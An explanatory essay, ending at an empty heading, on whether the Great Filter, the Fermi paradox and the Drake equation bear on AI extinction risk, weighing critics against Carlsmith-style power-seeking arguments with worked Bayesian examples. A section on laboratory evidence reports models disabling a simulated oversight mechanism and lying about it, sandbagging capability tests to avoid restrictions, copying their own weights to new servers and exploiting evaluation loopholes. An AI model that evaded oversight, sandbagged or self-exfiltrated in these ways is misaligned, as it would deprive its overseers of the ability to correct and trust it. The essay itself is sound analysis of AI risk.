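# Whether the Great Filter and other cosmic-scale concepts help in reasoning about AI risk

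## What the Great Filter is and what the dispute is about

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given piece of dead matter leads to a civilisation visible across space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the idea in *The Great Filter* (1998) to explain why astronomers see no trace of other civilisations. He argued that if the obstacle is not in humanity's past, it is probably in humanity's future. Some writers now suggest that advanced AI is that obstacle. Others borrow related ideas from cosmology and astrobiology (the study of life in the universe) to argue about how likely AI is to end humanity, or about how much the world would lose if it did.

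Critics think that claims that AI could cause human extinction rest on ungrounded speculation, close to science fiction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the idea of a murderous machine a Hollywood plotline and trace the worry to "dubious assumptions about the long-term evolution of life, intelligence, technology and society". One such assumption is that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Their counterexample is the Late Devonian, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support.

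People on the other side reply that the sky is one of the few sources of evidence about the very long run. The *Fermi paradox* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, holds that the reason the sky is empty bears on how likely humanity is to go extinct. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, add that if civilisations like ours hardly ever get much further, we may need to take more care than we have realised.

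Both camps use the terms "existential risk" and "superintelligence". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which is close to the definition in *Solving the Right Problem* (Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The dispute makes sense even if no such system exists, but much of it is about whether one could.

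### The silence and the Drake equation

At lunch in 1950, after a conversation about flying saucers, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning that later writers built on his question. It is puzzling that no spacefaring species has reached us, because slow ships would need something like 100 million years to cross the Milky Way and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, which is enough time for a hundred crossings.

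The Great Silence is the observation that no one has confirmed a sign of another technological civilisation, here or anywhere else. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the Great Silence and the expectation that a vast, old universe should contain many civilisations. (Usage varies. Hanson treats the two phrases as synonyms, while Mills and colleagues keep Fermi's name for the absence of visitors to Earth.)

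Without the expectation there is no paradox, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, link the expectation to models like the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote this formula in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting of about a dozen scientists at Green Bank, West Virginia. It gives the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose transmissions we could detect now:

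R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* explains the seven factors (SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence):

- R∗ is the number of stars suitable for intelligent life that form each year. In 1961 this was the only factor that anyone knew.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets. The Green Bank scientists guessed nearly all of them.
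- ne is the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life. They guessed about one. Thousands of discoveries of planets around other stars since 1995 put this guess and the one before it within a factor of two or three of modern estimates.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life actually appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges.
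- fc is the fraction of civilisations whose technology produces detectable signs.
- L is the average number of years for which a civilisation goes on producing them.

Drake compared the method to counting a university's students by multiplying the yearly intake by the length of the degree. The first six factors give the intake, which the Green Bank meeting put at roughly one new civilisation a year. Drake favoured an L of 10,000 years, which gives 10,000 civilisations. But if civilisations destroy themselves within a century or two of inventing radio, the same intake gives only one or two hundred. Estimates of the number of civilisations have ranged from one (ours) to several million. L is the factor that bears on the human future, and neither astronomy nor biology offers a way to measure it.

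According to Mills and colleagues, most people who search for signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the possible space. This is a fair objection to a puzzle about missing radio messages, but it has less force against Hanson's argument, which starts from a different observation.

### From dead matter to a visible civilisation

What Hanson wants explained is the absence of visible expansion: spread through space that changes stars or galaxies enough for distant astronomers to notice. He lists the stages on the way there, without claiming that the list is complete:

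1. a suitable star system, including organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. the stage humanity has reached
9. a colonisation explosion

Hanson expects the ninth stage because life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. He thinks our descendants will do the same with planets, then stars, then galaxies, so long as they keep competing with one another. A few colonists would be enough, even if everyone else preferred to stay home, and a million years, a short time in the history of the universe, would be ample. He also expects colonists to leave visible signs. Enough solar collectors orbiting a star would alter its light, and more advanced colonists might take stars apart. Yet lifeless physical processes account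 very well for the planets, stars and galaxies that astronomers observe, so it seems that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has given rise to such an explosion of colonization.

If all the steps between these stages were reasonably likely, a billion trillion stars would have produced many explosions. So at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson notes that even if life arose only once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why no explosion has reached us from any other galaxy.

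He gives an example of a filter that would be large enough. Using the fossil record and a model of picking locks by trial and error, he estimates that there were about nine hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. He adds two more hurdles, starting with the right sort of planet and not destroying ourselves at the end. If each of these eleven hurdles let through one candidate in a hundred, together they would let through one in 10^22, and there are roughly 10^22 stars in the visible universe. In this example, humanity has a one per cent chance of not destroying itself. But the data do not show that the hurdles are equally hard, and he wants to know how hard the last one is.

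Biologists have plausible accounts on which each past step was fairly easy, and technological optimists have plausible accounts on which expansion is feasible. If the sky is as empty as it looks, at least one of these accounts is wrong, and every past step that turns out to be easy leaves more of the improbability for the steps ahead. Finding microbes on Mars that had evolved independently of life on Earth would therefore be a bad sign for our future, because it would suggest that cells arise easily from dead matter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) makes the general point that the closer alien life is to our own stage of development, the worse the news, because it suggests that more of the past steps were easy.

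Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in biology, and the future dangers he stressed were nuclear war and ecological collapse rather than AI. His essay mentions machine intelligences as colonists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument that could apply to AI in a 2008 article, which Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) quotes at length. He argued that asteroids and supervolcanoes make poor filters because some civilisations would get lucky and escape, and that a better candidate is a technology that nearly all advanced civilisations discover and that ruins nearly all that do.

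The case for a filter rests on the absence of visible expansion, so a galaxy full of obvious engineering would refute it. The discovery of microbes would bear only on where the filter sits. A reader of that weblog overlooked this when he called the argument circular, complaining that rare life is taken to indicate a past filter and common life a future one. He also took the filter to be something that erases civilisations, and *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) similarly describes it as a lethal survival challenge. Bostrom's phrase "a probability barrier", which that paper also quotes, is a better description, because the filter may be the improbability of life starting at all, which kills nobody.

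### N, p and q

Verendel and Häggström reduce the nine stages to three quantities. N is the number of possibly habitable planets in the observable universe, perhaps 10^22. (Drake used N for the answer to his equation, which is a different quantity.) p is the chance that one of these planets reaches our stage, and q is the chance that a civilisation at our stage becomes visible across space. The expected number of visible civilisations is N·p·q. Astronomers have found none, which suggests that N·p·q is at most about 1.

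An expected number of about 1 is consistent with a count of zero. If each planet is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no successes is very nearly e^(−N·p·q), where N·p·q is the expected number of successes. That chance is 37 per cent if the expected number is 1, so an empty sky would be no surprise, but only about one in 22,000 if the expected number is 10. Verendel and Häggström call the relation a plausible conjecture, not a known truth, because an advanced civilisation might for some reason be invisible to us.

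With N at 10^22, the product p·q can be no larger than about 10^−22. An early filter acts mostly before the stage humanity has reached and makes p tiny, while a late filter acts mostly after that stage and makes q tiny. If one planet in a hundred produces something like us, q is at most 10^−20, and our chance of spreading visibly through space is practically zero. If p is instead 10^−22, the relation puts no limit on q. An early filter therefore removes one reason for alarm but leaves all the others in place, so it isn't reassurance, although people sometimes read it that way. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also point out that the filter doesn't have to be a single barrier, since a planet could pass one very improbable step and still face another.

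A tiny q also doesn't necessarily mean extinction. A civilisation might survive for a very long time without leaving its own system, because travel is too hard or too expensive, or because it cannot sustain such a long project politically. But to explain the silence, the reason would have to apply to nearly every civilisation, since one exception could fill the galaxy.

Arguments of this kind update probabilities, so their conclusions depend on the probabilities they start from. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose a woman has lost her keys and thinks it 60 per cent likely that they are at home and 40 per cent likely that they are at work. She searches the house, with a 25 per cent chance of missing the keys if they are there, and finds nothing. The weight on "home" is now 0.6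 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight on "work" is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 27 and 73 per cent. If she had started out 95 per cent sure that the keys were at home, the same search would have left her 83 per cent sure.

Learning that a past step was easy makes it more likely that the filter lies at one of the other steps, including those still ahead of us. How much more likely depends on the prior, and nobody has a well-founded prior for the filter. Verendel and Häggström show that the choice of prior can even determine whether finding life elsewhere would be bad news for humanity's future.

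### Four uses of cosmic ideas

Writers on AI do at least four different things with this material, and much of the quarrel comes from running them together.

People may use the Great Filter as evidence, claiming that the Great Silence, or some other fact about the cosmos, should change the probability that humanity comes to a bad end, and perhaps the probability that AI causes it. Anyone who claims this needs to give a prior and explain how likely an empty sky would be under each hypothesis.

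Some writers propose that AI is itself the filter, which is a causal claim about what AI does to civilisations in general. The astronomer Michael Garrett has made one such proposal. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) includes the widespread use of AI and robotics among the threats called the great filter. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives AI nearly the opposite role. It places the decisive filter before a civilisation can run a self-extending industry in space, and AI runs that industry once a civilisation gets that far.

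People can also use the same ideas to measure what is at stake. If humanity's descendants could settle a large part of the universe, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of the people now on Earth. The size of the loss is not evidence of its likelihood, and Richards and colleagues object that a large enough loss can make any risk look urgent, however improbable, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

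Finally, cosmic ideas may help people think or persuade each other. In National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, the astronomer Jill Tarter praises the Drake equation as a way "to organize our ignorance". One can value it for that without trusting any number it produces. Bareis and colleagues worry about the use of cosmic ideas to persuade, because apocalyptic language can draw political attention to scenarios that nobody can test.

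One of these uses can fail or succeed without the others doing the same. Even if the silence carries no information about AI, the number of stars within reach stays the same, and so does any argument about the stakes that rests on that number. If an AI that destroyed its makers would go on to colonise the galaxy, it would be a poor explanation for an empty sky, since we would expect to see the machines, but it would still have killed its makers. And a picture of the filter may help someone think clearly about long-run risk without being evidence that the risk is high.

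## Whether the case for AI extinction risk depends on cosmic ideas

The main arguments that AI could cause human extinction don't depend on cosmic ideas, although some critics think the worry rests on sweeping ideas about life, intelligence and the far future. If one removes every premise about the Fermi paradox, the Great Filter or the settlement of space, the conclusion still follows. This doesn't show that the conclusion is true, and many of the critics' objections have nothing to do with the cosmos.

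### What the critics object to

Bareis and colleagues studied what people have to assume for an AI catastrophe to seem plausible. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that paired AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. After removing duplicates they had 188 items, which they narrowed to 81 by reading first the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 articles. They looked at how its author defined AI and risk, handled time and probability, and how much attention the author paid to the money, hardware and politics that AI depends on.

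Many of the authors compare AI with human beings and treat its wins in games or its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as signs of general intelligence. A sizable share also link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that these authors tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how more computing would produce it.

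Bareis and colleagues are just as sceptical of the forecasts. One article claims that progress on AI agents built from language models could bring the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people intend) down to about 0.05 per cent. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think that numbers like these make guesses look objective. They also complain that almost nobody in the sample discusses chips, training data, investment or political conditions. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception. He doubts that AI could keep improving at an accelerating rate, because he thinks hardware progress is slowing and research is becoming less productive.

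This is good evidence about the 81 articles but weaker evidence about the case for AI risk as a whole, because a field with many weak papers can still contain a few strong arguments. The review also covers only indexed journals, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

Little in their list of assumptions concerns the cosmos except longtermism, the view that the welfare of possible future people should weigh heavily in what we do now. Bareis and colleagues say it implies a duty to maximise the total value in the universe. They also cite *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), in which Gebru and Torres trace talk of existential risk to seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements do look towards a future in space, so cosmic hopes may well be part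 of how people came to worry about AI. But this is a claim about who made the argument and why, and it could be true whether or not the argument is any good.

Richards and colleagues go after the argument itself. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause human extinction, and they set out to show why it is unlikely. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They think that none of these fits AI as it stands:

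- AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks, and it cannot maintain itself without them. A superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen.
- AI cannot hunt us unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous even if the AI were stupid.
- AI's effect on the climate is up to us, since people decide how many data centres to build.

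They concede that the answer could change if machines ran the whole economy, including the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. But they argue that such an economy would take a long time to build, and that people could see the danger and intervene at each major step. They say the best protection against an AI talking people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it is to work on the manipulation and fraud that already exist. They would fund some research into existential risk, but they don't think it belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

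This is the most useful part of the critique, because it names conditions under which its authors would start to worry.

The critics say that the idea of AI extinction came from fiction, that nobody has the data to estimate how likely it is, and that nobody can test it. Answering one of these objections doesn't answer the others. The critics also say that the idea distracts the public from present harms, which concerns the argument's effects rather than its soundness.

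### Fictional origins

The first charge is at best incomplete as history. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, traces the concern about losing control of machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he put forward in 1965. Good may have been wrong, but he gave an argument rather than a story. He reasoned that if a machine can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.

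Even if a novelist thought of the idea first, that wouldn't matter much, because an idea's origin doesn't determine how well it is supported. Richards and colleagues illustrate the danger of automated nuclear weapons with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Their point depends on whether a simple program wired to warheads could fire them by mistake, which an engineer can study without relying on the film.

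The same rule forbids using fiction as support. Someone who finds an AI takeover likely because it is easy to picture probably got the picture from a writer who chose it for its drama. Each added detail also makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to be true. I think the charge rightly applies to scenarios whose details come only from stories, such as a machine that becomes conscious and fears its own death, but not to arguments that don't need those details.

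### The arguments without the cosmos

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offers one of the most explicit versions of the case. He makes six claims about what will happen by 2070, each of which supposes that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people.
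2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
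6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The argument's central premise is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system with the wrong objective would therefore have a reason to gain power and resist correction, even if it hated no one.

None of the six claims mentions other civilisations, the Great Filter or the settlement of space. Carlsmith comes closest to a grand theory of evolution when he discusses the popular argument that, because the fate of chimpanzees now depends on more intelligent humans, our fate may come to depend on AI. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and they had no say in how humans evolved, whereas we can control much of how we build AI. Richards and colleagues refute the analogy by showing that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, but Carlsmith had already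 chosen not to rely on it.

Carlsmith's argument shares Hanson's assumption that capable agents gather resources and transform their surroundings. But Carlsmith supports it with what humans have done on Earth, such as building Tokyo and digging the Bingham Canyon Mine, so his argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has done the same in another galaxy.

The size of the universe comes up in connection with the sixth claim. Carlsmith judges an existential catastrophe by how far it reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He notes in a footnote that, oddly, some ways of making this precise could count learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought as an existential catastrophe. This affects what we call a catastrophe, but not the first five claims, which are about whether we lose control. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition of catastrophe,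 and someone who cares only about people alive today would still have good reason to object to permanent disempowerment.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne base the case for extinction risk on only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the ones that would.

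Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. The risk is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing gets a risk of one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. A risk of one in a thousand would require about 82 per cent confidence in each protection. Cappelen and colleagues think optimists have not justified such confidence.

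Their reasons for doubting each protection are all about conditions on Earth. Developers are putting a lot of money and talent into AI, and anyone who stops leaves the rewards to rivals. Powerful systems may come into conflict with us over scarce resources, or over our plans to control them. And no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable. They mention the Great Filter in a footnote, but not as a premise. They suggest there that an analysis of AI risk might help explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

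They also think the threat may not require superintelligence, which they are willing to call science fiction. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

Cappelen and colleagues hope that talking about survival will shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who will have to explain how we survive. This is partly fair, because anyone who is sure that we will survive is making a forecast and should give reasons for it. But showing that the optimists are speculating too shows only that nobody knows very much, not that destruction is likely.

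Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more traditional version of the case. It is hard to specify what we want an AI to do. Whatever its goal, the AI will probably find it useful to stay switched on, keep its goal and acquire resources. It may improve itself until it is far more intelligent than we are. When we notice that it isn't doing what we meant, it will resist our attempts to change it, and by then it will be able to outwit us. This version also uses no cosmic ideas, but it relies on rapid self-improvement, so Thorstad's doubts about accelerating growth are a serious objection to it. They matter less for Carlsmith's argument, which relies less on a sudden jump in ability.

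The report by Bengio and colleagues is more cautious. Its section on loss of control covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. The section contains no cosmic premise. It also defines the relevant capabilities by what a system observably does, whether or not the system is conscious, so the complaint about machine sentience doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues don't conclude that extinction is likely. They report that some experts find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

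Someone who thinks the absence of visible alien civilizations is a bad sign could add it to any of these arguments as further evidence, but none of them depends on it.

### Evidence about AI systems

The premises are about machines and the people who build them, so researchers can look for direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues collect a good deal of it.

Some of the evidence concerns how hard it is to give an AI the right goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Both results support a modest form of Carlsmith's third claim: training can produce a system that scores well on the trainer's measure but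 has learned the wrong thing.

In other experiments, models have behaved in ways that would undermine human oversight. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about this. Models have also scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) to new servers.

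These results also complicate the argument by Richards and colleagues, which relies on checkpoints, because a checkpoint helps only if people can tell that they have reached it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could release a system without discovering a dangerous ability. Some checkpoints will therefore be much easier to miss than others. This doesn't refute the argument, because nobody could hide the construction of a fully automated economy.

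These cases show that models can behave this way under some conditions, but they fall far short of showing that models generally will. In several of them the researchers set up the temptation, and in the oversight experiment they also made the model single-minded. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models which behaved like this in the laboratory typically failed in basic ways or were caught, and that no system could combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Such judgements go out of date quickly. In the same report, they note that the length of the tasks AI agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

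Even a serious loss of control outside the laboratory would not settle Carlsmith's fifth claim, because an AI that escapes some people's control may still be unable to defeat everyone's attempts to regain it. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, and we might still manage to contain them. Each incident could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that humanity has largely refrained from human cloning.

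This is close to what Richards and colleagues say about checkpoints. The disagreement is about how far to trust the checkpoints, and Carlsmith gives three reasons for caution. AI might improve too fast for institutions to learn from their mistakes. Developers who pay for safety might fall behind those who don't. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because seizing power too early would get it caught. The laboratory evidence bears only weakly on the third reason, and the other two depend on economic and political facts that no test of a model can settle.

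These arguments also leave a gap between disempowerment and extinction. Carlsmith's fifth claim is about disempowerment, which people might survive. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy all as destruction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a separate section on why extinction needs its own analysis. So even someone who accepts every premise in these arguments needs another reason to conclude that everyone dies. Carlsmith suggests some possible reasons, such as engineered weapons or indifference to the food, water and air that humans need, but nobody has observed anything that would show how likely these are.

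### What remains of the critique

The case for AI extinction risk is partly testable. Bareis and colleagues say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. For policy purposes, this is true of extinction itself, since nobody can wait to see whether it happens. But people can test many parts of the argument separately, such as whether AI systems plan over longer periods, whether they seek power without being told to, and whether companies release them despite warning signs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is organised around claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified.

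The later claims in the argument are harder to test. Experiments can provide some evidence about whether AI systems acquire unintended goals, but very little about whether a conflict between AI and all of humanity would end in permanent defeat, because no small-scale version resembles that conflict closely enough. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence does not yet reliably show whether today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control. Bareis and colleagues are therefore right to ask for premises more firmly connected to observable facts, and the fifth claim is the hardest to support in that way.

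Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent by May 2022. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. It comes from multiplying the probabilities of six claims, so small changes in each can greatly change the total. If all six were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61 per cent to give a total of 5 per cent. Raising each to 68 per cent would nearly double the total, yet hardly anyone can tell a 61 per cent chance from a 68 per cent chance on such questions. The estimate can help people identify where they disagree, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement.

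With ordinary risks, people avoid this problem by counting. An insurer who wants to know how often houses burn down can look at a large number of similar houses, which statisticians call a reference class. AI has no such class. Humanity has never built a superintelligence, and the extinctions that Richards and colleagues discuss involve evolved species, not designed machines. Dropping the cosmic ideas doesn't solve this, because the earthly arguments lack a reference class too. If anything, this lack explains why the cosmic ideas are attractive. Other civilisations that had built advanced AI would provide the missing reference class, but astronomers haven't found any other civilisations so far.

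## What an empty sky says about our future

Some writers try to infer humanity's prospects from the fact that we see no other civilisations. They reason that part of the Great Filter may lie ahead of us, so an empty sky should make us more worried about our future. Most people should become more worried, but how much depends on what they believed beforehand, and from many reasonable starting points the change should be small.

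### What the silence rules out

Suppose a woman assigns a probability of 40 per cent to an early filter, 10 per cent to a late filter and 50 per cent to no filter, in which case we should see civilisations expanding everywhere. She then learns that the sky is empty, which rules out "no filter". Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum gives 80 per cent for an early filter and 20 per cent for a late one. Her probability of a late filter has doubled, but she still thinks an early filter is four times as likely as a late one. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, also argues that an empty sky leaves the relative probabilities of early and late filters unchanged.

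A man who starts with 76 per cent for an early filter, 19 per cent for a late one and 5 per cent for none also ends up at 80 and 20 after seeing the same empty sky, but his probability of a late filter rises by only one point. Hers rose much more because she had given a crowded universe a 50 per cent chance.

The example assumes that a universe without a filter would certainly look inhabited. If the woman allows a one in five chance that it would look empty anyway, perhaps because advanced engineering is hard to recognise, then "no filter" keeps a weight of 10 and the probability she gives a late filter rises only to 17 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues reason similarly that if astronomers might be missing every civilisation for the same reason, the right answer lies between the prior and the answer that perfect observation would give.

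It also assumes that a late filter would explain the silence as well as an early one, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that a late filter that spared even one civilisation in a hundred would leave most of the silence unexplained. Recoverable collapses don't explain it either. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, mentions the Roman Empire and the Maya, and notes that a delay of a thousand years hardly matters when some planets are billions of years older than ours. So the woman's 10 per cent has to refer to near-universal, permanent failure. A one in ten chance that humanity destroys itself in a nuclear war would not amount to a late filter, because a risk of that size would spare nine civilisations in ten.

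### Life on Mars as bad news

We cannot tell from the silence alone whether the Great Filter is behind us or ahead of us, but other discoveries could help. Like Hanson, Bostrom thinks finding microbes on Mars would be bad news, and he hopes space probes will find the planet completely sterile. He reasons that if life had started independently on two planets around one star, it would probably have started millions of times across the galaxy. A fossil of something like a vertebrate would suggest that most of the past steps are not the filter, and he thinks it would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, Hanson (2021) argues that any evidence of aliens would be bad news unless it came from a civilisation visible on astronomical scales.

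Suppose the woman in the example splits her 80 per cent for an early filter equally between the origin of life and the later steps behind us, such as the origin of complex cells. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would remove the 40 points for the origin of life. That would leave 40 for the later past steps and 20 for a late filter, so the probability of a late filter would rise to one in three. A fossil vertebrate might leave only 5 points for past steps, which would raise that probability to 80 per cent.

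Finding Mars sterile would reassure her much less than finding microbes there would alarm her. Mars is a poor place for life, so it might be sterile even if life starts easily on better planets. If Mars had only a one in ten chance of having life in that case, finding none would lower her probability of a late filter from 20 per cent to 19.

Bostrom argues that life on Mars would be stronger evidence that life is common than life on Earth is, because Earth is a biased sample. Everyone who asks how common life is will find that it arose on their own planet, so we would expect to see life here whether it is common or extremely rare. Mars doesn't have this bias, because we could be here to look whether or not life arose there. This treatment of Earth is contested, and some rules for reasoning from one's own existence would change the woman's 4-to-1 ratio before she learned anything about Mars.

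The argument needs life to have started independently, since microbes that travelled between the planets on rocks would show only that life started once. Less obviously, it also needs evidence about the past steps to change our estimate of the future steps only by making them more likely to be the reason the sky is empty.

### How the prior decides

Verendel and Häggström tested this hidden premise. They split p, the chance that a planet reaches our stage, into r, the chance that it develops simple life, say at the level of amoebas, and s, the chance that simple life goes on to produce a civilisation like ours. With q, that gives three unknown probabilities. They treat the Great Silence as the failure of all N planets to produce a visible civilisation, when each had a chance r·s·q of doing so.

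Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each combination of r, s and q by (1 − r·s·q)^N, the chance of N failures. This factor is practically zero unless r·s·q is tiny. Finding simple life on one other planet multiplies the result by r, because a larger r makes the discovery more likely. Finding a civilisation at our own level multiplies it by r·s. Like Bostrom, they don't count our own evolution as evidence, though they say the question is unsettled.

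They tried three priors. Under the first, r, s and q are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This uniform prior isn't neutral, because it nearly rules out very small values. Perhaps life can start only when one long RNA molecule assembles by chance. That could easily make r smaller than 10^−50, but a uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of only 10^−50. So they also tried a log-uniform prior, which treats every power of ten between 10^−100 and 1 as equally likely, again with the three numbers independent. Finally, they made r, s and q the same number, drawn from the log-uniform distribution, to represent a suspicion that universes are either generally good at producing complexity or generally bad at it.

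Their graphs show which way the expected value of q moves in each case. With N at 10^22, their formula gives roughly these values:

| Prior | Before any evidence | After the silence | After the silence and simple life on one other planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.0043 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| Perfectly correlated, log-uniform | 0.0043 | 2 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−8 |

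Under both independent priors, finding life lowers the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom predicted. The silence limits how large the product of r, s and q can be, so evidence that r is large lowers the estimates of both s and q. If astronomers instead found a civilisation like ours, r and s would both have to be fairly large, and only a small q could explain the silence. The expected value of q would then fall to around 10^−19 under the uniform prior and 10^−21 under the independent log-uniform prior.

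When the three numbers are perfectly correlated, finding life raises q, because there is only one number to learn about and living microbes are evidence that it is larger. But the cube of that number still can't be much more than 10^−22, so q can't be much more than 5 × 10^−8. The discovery raises the chance of visible expansion about a hundredfold, but only to about one in forty million.

*Fermi and Lotka* reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. It argues that we should be glad to find complex life elsewhere, because this would make it more likely that advanced life can survive the universe's many hazards. In effect, it treats past and future dangers as correlated, which is reasonable for hazards such as gamma-ray bursts that can strike at any stage. However, its model of the hazards is too weak to explain the silence. The paper proposes that the share of species surviving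 n threats falls roughly as an inverse power of n. With the values it quotes for scientists' publication counts, 0.6 divided by n squared, about 6 species in 100,000 would survive a hundred threats. Starting from 10^22 planets with life, that would leave about 6 × 10^17 survivors, and reducing the number to one would take nearly 80 billion threats.

Verendel and Häggström think perfect correlation is a bit too extreme to be a very good prior, but they show that the result still holds after mixing in a small amount of the uniform prior, so that no combination of r, s and q has zero probability. They conclude that the intuition that alien life would be alarming has some appeal but requires some condition on the prior. In most sciences, either independent evidence supports the prior or there is enough data to outweigh it, and they see neither here.

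The middle column of the table matters more here. Under the uniform prior, the silence alone cuts q from one half to one twenty-fifth. Under the correlated prior, it cuts q by a factor of about twenty million. Under the independent log-uniform prior, it barely changes q. A person with that prior already expected an empty sky, like the man who began with 5 per cent on "no filter", because three numbers that can each be as small as 10^−100 were almost certain to have a tiny product. The starting value of 0.0043 comes from the cutoff at 10^−100, which Verendel and Häggström call somewhat arbitrary, so only the changes in q mean much.

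### Whether there was a paradox to begin with

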